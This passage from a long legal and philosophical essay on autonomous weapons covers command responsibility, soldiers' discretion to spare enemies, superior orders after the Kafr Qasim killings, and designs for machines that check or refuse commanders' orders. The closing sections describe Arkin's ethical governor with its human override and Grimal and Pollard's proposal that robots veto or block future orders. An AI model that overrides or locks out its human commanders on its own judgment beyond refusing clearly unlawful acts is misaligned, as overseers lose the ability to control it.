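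Buchan and Tsagourias blur this distinction when they say that a soldier lacks *mens rea* because of his mental impairment. An impaired soldier who mistook the farmer for a scarecrow would lack it, but then there is probably no underlying crime, so the example assumes what they need to prove.

### Legal personality and the ability to break rules

Some of Spadaro's objections would no longer apply if states changed the law, but others would apply until engineers built a different kind of machine. We can tell which are which by considering each change without the other.

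First, suppose that parliaments declare the worm a legal person without changing its code, much as they have done for companies. Spadaro describes how American courts can convict a corporation of crimes its agents commit on its behalf, and can fine it or take away its licence. But those penalties affect the company's managers and owners, and the company has a state of mind in law only because courts attribute its staff's states of mind to it. If nobody involved in releasing the worm had a guilty mind, a court would have no guilty mind to attribute to the worm.

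Now suppose the law stays the same, but the worm is replaced by software that understands why hospitals are protected. This software could act on that reason in unfamiliar networks, knowingly disregard it, and change its conduct because someone explained what it did wrong.

| Spadaro's objection | Would legal personality answer it? | Would the ability to break rules answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control is a relation between individuals | Only formally | Partly, since an officer could instruct the software much as he instructs soldiers |
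| Discipline, promotion and ideology do not fit | No | Partly, since criticism could change what it does |
| Nobody can refer it to prosecutors | Yes, if courts also received jurisdiction over it | No |
| Nobody can punish it | Only in the way that courts punish companies | Not by itself |
| It lacks *mens rea* | No, unless courts attribute a human's state of mind to it | Largely |
| Its lack of *mens rea* is not an excuse | No | Yes |

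The objections about *mens rea* are closely related to the condition that a subordinate must be able to break rules. Something that can knowingly break a rule can have a guilty mind in roughly the sense that criminal law needs, while something that cannot lacks that mental state as well as blame. The objection about prosecutors is independent of the condition. States could answer it without making the worm any more like a soldier, and it would still apply to software that understood the law perfectly.

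Punishment falls somewhere between the two. A threat of punishment deters only someone who can see how to avoid it, so deterrence requires some ability to follow rules. But retribution may also require that the offender can suffer, as Sparrow thought, and something able to break a rule may still be unable to suffer.

### Whether a weapon acts at all

The worm may not even satisfy the *actus reus*, because that normally includes an act. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, asks whether anything a weapon does counts as its own act in criminal law, and considers three theories.

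Gabriel Hallevy, a lawyer who defends criminal liability for AI systems, treats any outward physical performance as an act, whether or not anyone willed it. On his definition, a robot acts when its hydraulic arm moves, even if a human is moving the arm by remote control. This is too broad to be useful, because it seems to imply that a crane acts too.

On the traditional theory, an act is a bodily movement that expresses a person's will. Gaeta cites the Italian lawyer C. Piergallini, who argues that an AI system "does not act, but it is acted upon", because its behaviour comes from an algorithm that humans created, however unpredictable the results. The worm very likely has no will, but Piergallini's reason for denying that it acts is not quite right. People's characters also come from causes they did not choose, yet courts attribute people's acts to them rather than to their parents.

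Under a third theory, common in Germany and the Netherlands, conduct is an act if it has an impact in the social sphere. Gaeta agrees with Dafni Lima that current AI systems are too new to have acquired enough social meaning. On this view, later systems might acquire it, perhaps merely because people get used to talking about them as agents. It would be odd if the colonel's liability could change for that reason while the worm stayed the same.

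Gaeta argues that the person who uses the weapon performs the act. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the Rome Statute separates the act of directing an attack from the circumstance that civilians are its object. The colonel directed an attack when he released the worm, even though a fault caused it to hit a hospital, just as he would have if he had fired a missile that went off course. His guilt then depends on what he knew and intended. According to Gaeta, the Yugoslavia tribunal seems to have accepted recklessness about whether the people under attack were civilians, while the rules of the International Criminal Court require intent on that point too. A reckless colonel might therefore be guilty before the tribunal but not before the International Criminal Court, and neither court would need to attribute a state of mind to the worm.

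If this is correct, Buchan and Tsagourias's second approach fails along with the first, because the worm does not perform even the outward part of a crime. A sergeant who released the worm would be the subordinate, but if the colonel released it himself, no subordinate was involved.

Gaeta's comparison with an ordinary missile may seem to assume that the worm is a weapon like any other, which Buchan and Tsagourias deny. If a colonel sends out a patrol and one of the soldiers decides to shoot a prisoner, the shooting is the soldier's act, whereas the attack on the hospital is the colonel's. The best explanation for this difference is that the soldier understood the situation and could have been guided by the rule against killing prisoners. Gaeta's conclusion therefore fits well with the rule-breaking condition, although her argument does not mention it.

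A similar dispute concerns the responsibility of states. Bérénice Boutin argues that when humans cannot intervene in a weapon's operation, the link with human conduct may be too weak to attribute the attack to a state in the usual way. She suggests treating the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control, as a private group might. Gaeta replies that this is unnecessary, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever weapon they use.

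### Machines that opponents must treat as combatants

An enemy officer who discovers the worm has to predict what it will do next. He may find it useful to think that it wants to reach the radar and believes that the hospital's network leads there. In *The Combatant's Stance*, Ohlin (2016) argues that soldiers who face a sophisticated autonomous weapon will have to interpret it this way. He models this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we explain and predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

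Ohlin holds that a commander can be liable for what the weapon does whether or not it is a responsible agent, so his case does not depend on the stance. Even if opponents must treat the weapon as a combatant, he does not conclude that a court should do the same when it judges the commander. This seems wise, because the stance shows only that treating the weapon as a combatant helps to predict what it does. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish may predict its next move very well by assuming that it wants his bishop, but that does not show that the program could cheat.

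Ohlin instead bases the commander's liability on indirect perpetration, which treats the weapon as an instrument. The German lawyer Claus Roxin proposed the relevant version of this doctrine for human organisations after considering the case of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. An Israeli court convicted Eichmann and rejected his claim to have been a mere cog in a machine. Under Roxin's proposal, someone can commit a crime *through* an organisation if it carries out his orders as a matter of course and will replace any member who refuses. Ohlin thinks this fits a real machine at least as well as a bureaucracy. The weapon's discretion is no obstacle, since Eichmann's officials also decided many details for themselves.

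Many lawyers used to think that the instrument had to be innocent, as when someone tricks a child into carrying a bomb. That requirement would have been a problem for Eichmann's prosecutors, because the men under him were guilty too. Some national systems have dropped it, and the Rome Statute does not include it. Ohlin can therefore argue that the commander would still be liable even if some future weapon were itself a guilty agent.

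Buchan and Tsagourias borrow part of this doctrine when they suggest in a footnote that the ease of replacing a weapon is evidence of the commander's control. But Eichmann's men were replaceable, and rifles are too, so we cannot use replaceability to distinguish a subordinate from a tool.

Ohlin's theory works badly for the colonel in this case, who had no wish to harm a hospital. It works well for a colonel who sends the worm to shut one down, because he wants the result, as Eichmann wanted his organisation to do what it did. Ohlin acknowledges the problem. He expects many commanders to be merely reckless in deploying autonomous weapons, and complains that international criminal law has no equivalent of manslaughter for them. Buchan and Tsagourias at least address cases like this colonel's, since they turned to command responsibility because it can reach negligent commanders.

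Some evidence suggests that military staff already see autonomous weapons as agents of a kind. Spadaro cites Verdiesen's *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2020), which surveyed military and civilian personnel at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Respondents tended to attribute more agency, meaning a capacity to think and plan, to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. This is not very surprising, since the operator does the thinking for such a drone. The comparison also doesn't show whether anyone regarded the weapon as a colleague or a subordinate.

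Spadaro is right that perceptions like these do not make a weapon a moral agent in law. But an officer who thinks of the worm as a capable planner may check its reports less carefully, which is the kind of misplaced trust that Buchan and Tsagourias warn commanders against.

### Proposals to change the doctrine

Perhaps states should extend command responsibility to machines even if the present law does not cover them. Spadaro says they could do this by amending the Rome Statute, agreeing on a new treaty, or changing their military manuals and penal codes until customary law followed. She lists Peter Margulies's "Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable" (2017) and Neha Jain's "Autonomous Weapons Systems: New Frameworks for Individual Responsibility" (2016) among the proposals that would reshape the doctrine to allow for some kind of machine crime. Margulies would hold commanders to a standard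 he calls dynamic diligence, which requires them to keep monitoring a weapon and adjusting its limits while it is in use.

Spadaro replies that such changes are neither necessary nor useful. She argues that if no human subordinate has committed a crime, the superior's liability would have to be based on negligence. A person "in putative control" (Crootof's phrase) would then always be liable, she says, contrary to the principle that nobody should be punished without fault. She would rather ensure that some human has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible for what it does, so that the ordinary doctrine can apply to that person's superior.

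"Always" seems too strong. A reformed doctrine could keep the requirements that the commander should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable measures. A court would then acquit a colonel who had tested the worm properly and switched it off at the first sign of trouble. It would convict one who had ignored the training exercise, but he was at fault. Article 28 already punishes military commanders for negligence, so the objection cannot be to punishing negligence as such.

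Spadaro's worry is more convincing as one about proportion. Critics already complain that command responsibility convicts superiors of crimes much worse than their own failures. At present, some person has at least committed the crime that the superior should have prevented. Under the extended doctrine, the colonel could be convicted, because of careless testing, in connection with a war crime that nobody had committed. A legislature that wanted to punish him for the careless testing could make that an offence, with a suitable name and sentence, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the worm was anyone's subordinate.

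## The soldier who chooses not to shoot

Soldiers sometimes use less force than the law of war allows. George Orwell, who fought for the Spanish Republic in the 1930s, once saw a half-dressed enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at a hundred yards, but he also held back because the man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature rather than one of the fascists he had come to shoot.

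The philosopher Michael Walzer discusses Orwell's story in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) uses the story to illustrate an argument against autonomous weapons. Walzer also describes British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, who spotted a German soldier enjoying the spring weather within range of their rifles. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) adds that their sergeant told them they should have killed the man, who would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

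Firing would have been lawful in both cases. Neither man had surrendered, and neither was a prisoner or too badly wounded to fight. An enemy soldier is otherwise a lawful target, even while bathing or smoking a cigarette. Holding fire was lawful too, so these soldiers exercised discretion without breaking the law. An army can narrow that discretion through orders. Orwell (1943) observed in *Looking back on the Spanish war* that discipline is much the same in every army, and that officers have to enforce their orders with punishment if necessary. If an officer had ordered Orwell to shoot the running man, holding fire would have been disobedience but not a violation of the law of war.

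Some critics think autonomous weapons are objectionable mainly because they lack this kind of discretion. If they are right, such a weapon could be objectionable even if it never attacked a hospital or a surrendering soldier.

### The freedom not to fire

In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus objects to autonomous weapons because they replace human agency with artificial agency. He accepts that such a weapon only carries out targeting decisions made by its human programmers. But a soldier who is about to fire can still decide not to, perhaps because he pities "the poor sod" in front of him, and Leveringhaus thinks a machine lacks this ability to do otherwise. He doesn't claim that soldiers have a duty to spare lawful targets, and he thinks mercy may be inappropriate towards a genocidal militia on its way to commit a massacre.

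The phrase "ability to do otherwise" is a little misleading here. Orwell's mercy would have been just as much his own if, as in Frankfurt's example, somebody had been waiting to knock his rifle aside if he tried to shoot. A more plausible difference between him and the machine is that he held fire because of something he noticed about the man that nobody had told him to look for.

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was also concerned about the number of deaths. Heyns (2017) distinguished whether autonomous weapons *can* comply with the law from whether they *should* have power over life and death. On the second question, he pointed out that people sometimes hold back even when the law, and perhaps ethics, would let them use force. If armies set their weapons to use all the force the law allows, some people whom a soldier would have spared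 will die. Heyns also objected that these people would have nobody to appeal to.

It is hard to say how many people this would affect. Heller cites Vietnam War statistics in which about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat, and concludes that the mere possibility of mercy is a poor argument against autonomous weapons. But this figure doesn't measure how many enemies were spared. A soldier who shot in twenty fights might still have let somebody go in the twenty-first. Heyns's concern also leaves out the deaths that mercy causes. The British soldiers at Anzio could not know what the German would do later, and their sergeant was worried about his own men's lives.

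### The argument of *Programmed to Obey*

The international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) at least as well as humans do. They would still normally insist on meaningful human control, a phrase other writers use loosely. Shany and Shereshevsky take it to mean that a human can intervene in the targeting decision while the attack is under way. The earlier decisions to design and deploy the weapon do not count.

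Shany and Shereshevsky's first reason is that the choice itself matters, whatever the motive. A soldier may hold fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim. They see some merit in arguments based on compassion but do not want to depend on them, because soldiers also feel anger and hatred. They want it to remain possible, until the moment the weapon fires, for someone to depart from the script.

Shany and Shereshevsky connect this possibility with human dignity. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, which holds that people partly shape their own lives. A soldier who can refuse to shoot is more than a cog in a machine, and the man he is aiming at can hope he will refuse. They think this hope is valuable even if it is usually disappointed, because a dignified life includes the sense that nobody has settled one's fate in advance.

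Their other main reason comes from the structure of the law. Nobody seriously disputes that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Shany and Shereshevsky say this is because the law treats violence as a compromise with a bad situation. Armies usually use only some of the force available to them, but the two scholars argue that autonomous weapons could use all of it, all the time, against every lawful target, so that a war might become almost total without anyone breaking a rule.

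Shany and Shereshevsky admit that no rule of IHL expressly requires human control. One possible basis for such a requirement is the Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies. But they recognise that states may reject obligations that lawyers derive from such general principles, and that military lawyers could equally use the principle of military necessity to justify more harm.

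Shany and Shereshevsky find more support in human rights law, especially the right to life. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, stated that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about this right. It said that states should not put them into operation without first establishing that their use would be lawful. IHL usually takes priority during fighting because it is more specific. However, Shany and Shereshevsky argue that it does not address whether a human must make the decision, and that human rights law could fill this gap, as some scholars think it does for privacy. This is possible, but the committee did not answer the questions it raised, and Shany and Shereshevsky themselves doubt that states will accept their reading.

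Shany and Shereshevsky add two caveats. First, other considerations could outweigh their argument, particularly if autonomous weapons greatly reduced the suffering in war. A state would have to make a strong case for this, preferably in the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Second, engineers might build a weapon that imitates human restraint and sometimes spares lawful targets. They concede that this would weaken the argument from the structure of IHL, but are less sure how it would affect the argument from choice, because the weapon's restraint would also be programmed. They see few signs that states plan to build such a weapon, and they worry that it might also reproduce human vengefulness.

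### A duty to exercise discretion

Shany and Shereshevsky want somebody to be free to refuse. Eliav Lieblich, another international lawyer, defends a stronger requirement. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to government experts in Geneva, Lieblich (2016) compared using force against individuals to using administrative power, which officials must exercise with proper discretion.

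Suppose an official with discretion over taxi licences decides in January to refuse everyone with a criminal record. In June he turns down a man who stole a bicycle thirty years ago. The man can reasonably complain that nobody considered his case. Lieblich calls discretion of this kind "bound" and regards decisions based on it as arbitrary. He thinks an autonomous weapon binds its users' discretion in the same way, because its algorithms settle in advance how it will treat people nobody has yet seen. He limits this claim to machines incapable of human-like metacognition, roughly the ability to examine and revise their own thinking.

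Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti develop the argument in a 2016 chapter, "The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare". Heller quotes their claim that a machine's "inner deliberation" is controlled by earlier human decisions, because the machine cannot alter its algorithms through anything like human learning. This is less convincing for weapons that keep learning in use, such as the aircraft Sparrow imagined, although such a weapon could adjust itself after many attacks without reconsidering any of them.

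The two arguments give different answers about a soldier who fires at every lawful target without thinking. Shany and Shereshevsky need not object, because he could have held his fire. On Lieblich's view, he seems to have failed in a duty, even if he would still have fired after thinking about it. But an enemy soldier has a much weaker claim than the man who wants a taxi licence. As Heller points out, IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants at any time unless they are out of the fight, for example because they have surrendered. If an army needs no special reason to shoot one enemy soldier rather than another, it is not obvious why someone must first consider his case individually.

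### An invented example

In an invented example, 100 lawful targets come within range of a company of soldiers in a month, and the soldiers spare 15 of them. A machine that used all the force the law allows would kill all 100. Heyns worries about the 15 extra deaths. Engineers could prevent them by programming the machine to spare 15 people at random. It would then kill 85, the same number as the soldiers.

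But the machine would mostly spare the wrong people. Suppose that 20 of the 100 can't hurt anyone at that moment, like the man with the trousers, while the other 80 are firing or carrying ammunition. The soldiers might spare 12 of the 20 and only 3 of the 80. A machine choosing at random would on average spare 3 of the 20 and 12 of the 80. The engineers could improve its choices by giving it a list of people to spare, such as anyone who is bathing, asleep or half-dressed.

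| | Spared among the 20 who look harmless | Spared among the 80 who are fighting | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 12 | 3 | 85 |
| Machine set to the legal limit | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Machine that spares 15 at random | 3 on average | 12 on average | 85 |
| Machine with a list | 15 | 0 | 85 |

The machine with the list seems at least as merciful as the soldiers, and their sergeant would probably prefer it to both the soldiers and the random draw. It still has some practical disadvantages. It misses 5 of the 20 because its makers did not think of everything. The list may not include a man who has sat down to cry over a letter, for example. The enemy may also work out what is on the list and have messengers imitate it so that they are spared. Better software might reduce both problems.

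Even if a machine following a list spared the man with the trousers, nobody would have looked at him and seen a fellow creature. Walzer thinks this recognition is at the heart of our moral rules about war. Losing it is a real loss, but mostly for the army that uses the machine and the society that sends that army, since the man survives either way.

Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that he has lost hope because the machine's list already determines his fate. But the random machine leaves him some hope, since he has a 15% chance of survival and nobody knows beforehand whether he will be lucky. If a soldier's whim is enough to keep the future open, it is hard to see why a lottery isn't. The best answer is probably that a whim, unlike a lottery result, belongs to somebody. In that case, it matters much more that a person chose than whether the outcome was open.

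### Restraint set in advance

Commanders often limit soldiers to less force than the law permits by issuing rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may fire. They could restrict a machine in a similar way, for example by setting it to attack only tanks or to leave retreating troops alone, and it would then also use less force than the law permits. Shany and Shereshevsky's prediction about machines is therefore a prediction about how commanders will set them.

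This also weakens their argument from the structure of IHL. They acknowledge that others in the chain of command, as well as the soldier, may choose not to attack. A general who decides in advance which targets a machine may attack has used the permission that IHL gives him. In general, people who are free to choose may do so by adopting a policy. A shopkeeper who may open or close on Sundays can decide in January to open every Sunday that year, and the law does not require him to reconsider each week.

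However, commanders may be unwilling, for practical reasons, to program much mercy. The soldiers in the example each let one man go, and nobody adds up the total. A commander who wanted the same result from a machine would have to record a decision to spare 15 enemy soldiers in every 100, then defend it to his superiors after one of the 15 had killed somebody. He might well prefer the legal limit. Leaving the choice to soldiers may therefore save lives that no policy would, which is a better argument for their discretion than the one from dignity.

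Heller argues that the machine never makes a choice. It follows general targeting rules set by humans, so the humans who decided what kinds of people and objects it would attack made the decision to kill. He points out that soldiers have long attacked without choosing individual targets. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a suspected enemy position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back. A Mark 46 torpedo launched from a helicopter seeks out any submarine in range. Nobody in these cases could notice a man holding up his trousers, and neither could a bombardier at 25,000 feet.

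So if it is wrong to remove the chance of sparing him, much of ordinary warfare is wrong for the same reason. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that a gunner can stop firing at any moment, whereas the officer who launched an autonomous drone may have no further say in what it attacks. That difference is real, but it does little to help a man the gunner cannot see.

Shany and Shereshevsky's view of software that recommends targets to a human officer raises a similar problem. They think such software is compatible with human agency even if the officer nearly always defers to it, because he keeps the "formal ability to choose". But an officer who approves all 100 targets from the example without hesitation causes as many deaths as the machine set to the legal limit. Shany and Shereshevsky would say that he could at least have refused, but this possibility seems to have very little value if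 he never seriously considers refusing.

### Human discretion and cruelty

Heller also objects that people who praise human mercy tend to forget human cruelty. He cites the Early Warning Project, which monitors mass killing and listed 20 places where armed groups were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Mercy also can't prevent mistakes, and he cites an estimate that 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification. A machine that identified people more accurately might save far more civilians than compassionate soldiers do.

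The figures are about civilians, whereas Orwell and the soldiers at Anzio spared enemy combatants. But the objection still has some force, because a soldier who is free to spare an enemy is usually also able to shoot a prisoner. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this problem by valuing choice instead of compassion. This doesn't help much, since a soldier who shoots a prisoner has made a choice too. They are more convincing when they allow that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument.

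If engineers ever built a weapon that could not attack civilians or prisoners but could decide for itself to spare a lawful target, for reasons nobody had specified in advance, Heller's objection would not apply to it. Leveringhaus would then have to explain why its ability to hold fire was inferior to Orwell's.

### Whether discretion makes someone a subordinate

Shany and Shereshevsky expressly set aside the question of who is responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law. They mention criminal responsibility mainly to support a point about agency. They note that soldiers are under great pressure in battle, but we still think they have enough choice to be guilty of crimes. Leveringhaus's (2022) later survey of the ethical objections to these weapons also treats responsibility gaps, human dignity and the loss of human agency as separate arguments.

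Their argument bears on whether armies should use autonomous weapons, but it has little bearing on whether such a weapon could be a subordinate. A superior answers only for subordinates' crimes, and neither shooting the man with the trousers nor letting him go would have been a crime. If the company in the example had shot all 100 lawful targets, its captain would have had nothing to answer for as the soldiers' superior.

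A soldier who has never spared anyone is still a subordinate, and so is one whose orders leave him no discretion, because he can still break the law. The machine with the list may seem more humane than either soldier, but it can't commit a crime for which a commander could be held responsible. Even the imagined weapon that selects on its own whom to spare would fail the rule-breaking condition, because its makers have removed every unlawful option.

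Having discretion and being able to break rules are probably connected somehow. To be guided by the rule against shooting people who surrender, a soldier must understand what surrender is and why it matters, and seeing the enemy as a fellow creature may help him understand this. If a machine cannot see any reason to let the man with the trousers go, it may not understand the rule on surrender either. But this is weak evidence, because a soldier can obey the law scrupulously and still show no mercy when it allows him to kill.

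When the sergeant at Anzio told his men why they should have fired, they could understand the reason, argue with it or act on it the next time. That ability is more relevant to being a subordinate than their choice not to shoot. They would have been just as open to correction if they had shot the German and he had told them to save their ammunition. If a random draw inside a machine had spared the German, the sergeant could only have asked someone to change the setting.

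## Unlawful orders and machines that refuse them

On 29 October 1956, the day Israel went to war with Egypt, Israeli border police killed 48 Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim, an Israeli village near the Jordanian border. Twenty-three of the dead were children. Most of the victims were coming home from work and did not know they were breaking a curfew.

The brigade commander, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, had moved the start of the nightly curfew from a later hour to 5 p.m. The village's mayor learned of the change only half an hour before it took effect, when about 400 villagers were at work outside the village. Major Shmuel Malinki, who commanded the border police battalion, testified that he had asked Shadmi what should happen to people who came back late because they didn't know about the curfew. According to Malinki, Shadmi replied with an Arabic phrase that people say about the dead, "God have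 mercy on him". Shadmi denied it. Akevot, an Israeli research institute that has published many of the records, reports that the first official commission of inquiry preferred Shadmi's account. But JTA's *Military Tribunal Terms Shooting Order in Kfar Kassem Illegal* reported that the military court that tried the policemen found his order "manifestly illegal".

Malinki passed the order on, and Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan's platoon carried it out at Kafr Qasim. The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago* reports that two of the three units given the order ignored it. Dahan later claimed he had had no choice, but the judges rejected this, partly because other officers had realised that they had to disobey.

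In October 1958 the court convicted eight of the eleven defendants and sentenced them to between seven and seventeen years in prison. The presiding judge, Benjamin Halevy, held that soldiers need not examine the legality of every order, and may not disobey just because they feel an order might be illegal. But they must disobey an order whose illegality waves over it "like a black flag", so that anyone can see it without a lawyer's help. *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013) argues that the judges and the struggle between the two main attorneys both shaped this doctrine.

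An appeal court and then other authorities shortened the sentences, and every convicted man was free by November 1959. A separate court acquitted Shadmi of all charges related to the killings and fined him ten Israeli cents for changing the curfew without authority.

Time's *Israel Day of Atonement* quotes Halevy explaining that he had not imposed life sentences because none of the eight had initiated the order and all had "acted as instruments" in carrying it out. One of them, the squad commander Shalom Ofer, later said they had acted automatically, without thinking. But if the men had literally been instruments, like their rifles, it would have made no sense to convict them. They were guilty because they could see whom they were shooting and could have refused.

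### Superior orders and the duty to disobey

Article 33 of the Rome Statute gives a defence to some people who commit crimes under orders. The defendant must meet three conditions.

1. He was legally obliged to obey the government or superior who gave the order.
2. He did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence of superior orders applies mainly to war crimes. It might help a private who seizes a farmer's lorry on his officer's orders, believing that this is a lawful requisition when the law treats it as pillage.

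The Nuremberg tribunal did not accept superior orders as a defence, although it could take them into account in sentencing. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein supported this strict view all his life, according to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). Some critics call Article 33 of the Rome Statute a dangerous retreat from Nuremberg, but *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* argues that it reflects the traditional law. *Guilty of Obedience* (2026) reads the article as an excuse for subordinates who are not in a position to see that an order is criminal.

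In the case of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu, the International Criminal Court narrowed the defence further. The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* explains that the trial judges limited it to people who commit a crime themselves, excluding those who only assist. They also held that an order to commit a war crime is always manifestly unlawful if the same conduct is also a crime against humanity.

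If obeying orders were always a legal defence, only the person who gave the order would be held responsible for a massacre, and he might be dead, out of reach or given only a token fine. The law holds his subordinates responsible too, which gives each of them a reason to stop it. This works only if they can understand an order, recognise what is wrong with it and act on that judgment. A person needs nearly the same abilities to break a rule.

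States differ on which orders a soldier should refuse. According to Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), American and British doctrine is that soldiers should refuse unlawful orders. Under the German rule, a soldier should also refuse an order that violates human dignity, is of no use to the service or requires more than anyone could reasonably expect of him.

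American and German courts responded differently to two officers who objected to the Iraq war. In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy because he thought the war was illegal. An American court would not consider that argument, and he left the army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. A German major refused to work on a NATO computer project that might have supported the war, and in 2005 a federal court acquitted him on grounds of conscience. The German judges said that the law requires a "thinking" obedience. Both men objected to taking part in the war at all, whereas a soldier who refuses to shoot villagers is objecting to a particular order.

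Machines can make this duty harder to fulfil even if a human still pulls the trigger. Dahan's men had the villagers in front of them. But if an officer orders a drone operator to destroy a lorry because software has identified it as a rocket launcher, the operator may be unable to tell that it is full of farm workers. The order may be terribly wrong without looking unlawful to the operator. Australian law, for instance, protects someone from conviction if he could not reasonably have known that the order he followed was unlawful. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* (2023), therefore argues that soldiers need procedures for questioning the output of such systems, and other evidence to check it against, before anyone gives the order.

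### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building refusal into the weapon itself. His design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each lethal action before the weapon can carry it out. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how humans would authorise and override such a machine.

Before a mission, people encode two sets of constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and define what the machine must never do. Obligations come from the mission's rules of engagement and specify which targets the machine must attack, and where. The governor permits the machine to fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and an obligation requires it. But the machine is not free to spare a target it is obliged to attack, the way the soldiers at Anzio spared the German.

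A human can reverse the governor's decision in either direction.

| Governor's decision | Human override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon cannot fire |

One operator can stop the weapon immediately. Overriding the governor to make it fire requires two people, ideally the operator and a superior, who must each send a separate coded message. The software shows the operator every prohibition the attack would break, and the operator must acknowledge each one. It then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues say the machine has then become an extension of the soldier, who takes full responsibility. They add that it might be wiser to leave out this kind of override.

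They compute the result with an "exclusive or", which reverses the governor's decision whenever an override is on. Taken literally, this is dangerous. Suppose an operator overrides a permission to fire because she has seen a child near the target. A moment later the governor detects the child too and withdraws its permission. If her override is still on, it now reverses the refusal, and the weapon can fire. The rule about two people should prevent this, but only if the software reapplies it each time the governor's decision changes.

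Arkin and colleagues present this partly as an answer to Sparrow, who thought nobody could justly be held responsible for such a machine's crimes. In their system, an operator reads and accepts each of the mission's obligations, then types his name to take responsibility for the mission. This makes it easy to find out whom to question, but blaming him may be unfair, since he may have accepted a list that looked complete but was not.

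They also ask whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". But they add that if the robot cannot understand an order's ethical consequences, responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it. Dahan went to prison for failing to refuse, but the robot's responsibility is more like that of Sellars's clock, which ought to chime on the quarter hour. Somebody has a duty to make sure that the robot refuses, just as somebody has a duty to make sure that the clock chimes.

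The design did not get far. The team built part of the component that advises operators and added it to existing mission-planning software. To test it, an experimenter posed as a new user and planned two missions based on real events. In one, from 2006, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the software correctly showed that the user was obliged to fire on the fighters but prohibited from firing near cultural property. The test showed that the software could display the right rules, but not that a robot could apply them in battle. Arkin and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. Twelve years later, Grimal and Pollard still treated the governor as something that might become possible one day, and no armed force is publicly known to have adopted it.

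Even a finished governor would depend on information from the rest of the machine. The cyber weapon that misclassified a hospital's network as an air-defence system would pass a check against attacking hospitals, because the check would rely on that classification.

### Robot rules of engagement

Arkin's governor checks what a weapon is about to do. Grimal and Pollard propose a machine that would also check human commanders' orders. They imagine future robots that could refuse an order or stop it from reaching the soldiers who would carry it out. Their "robot rules of engagement" divide the decision into four stages.

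1. The machine checks that the order really comes from someone entitled to give it.
2. It applies the main rules on attacks. It asks whether the target is military, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. It keeps asking as the situation changes.
3. It compares the order with treaties, the customs of war and national military manuals. It also looks for signs that the commander is acting out of something like revenge or fear for himself.
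4. If the order passes, the machine lets it through, and may continue to monitor it. If the order fails, the machine refuses.

The machine can refuse in three ways. In a passive refusal, it tells the commander what it has noticed, and he may give a similar order again. In an active refusal, it rejects the order immediately but still allows similar ones. In a preventative refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future.

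Grimal and Pollard apply the test to several invented cases. In one, a fighter pilot decides to shoot down an enemy aircraft, but the machine has information that the debris might hit people below whom he has not considered, so it refuses, passively or actively. In another, a robot is ordered to get information "by any means necessary". It should ask what this means, but must refuse to torture even if nobody answers. Grimal and Pollard say it must refuse even if national doctrine seems to allow torture, as when the Bush administration defined the word very narrowly. In their scheme, a military manual can add detail to a treaty but cannot weaken it.

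Grimal and Pollard's most extreme case is a submarine that receives an order to launch nuclear missiles and then loses contact with headquarters. The machine assesses that someone may have changed the order since then, or given it maliciously in the first place. Grimal and Pollard recommend a passive refusal, in which the machine only gives a warning, rather than a preventative one, even though a mistake would be worst in this case. They expect humans to keep control of strategic decisions.

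A warning may still be valuable. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Grimal and Pollard suggest that their test might have prevented this by detecting the aircraft's civilian signal. The navy's own investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending towards them. In a case like this, the machine only needs to detect that the crew's reports contradict its data.

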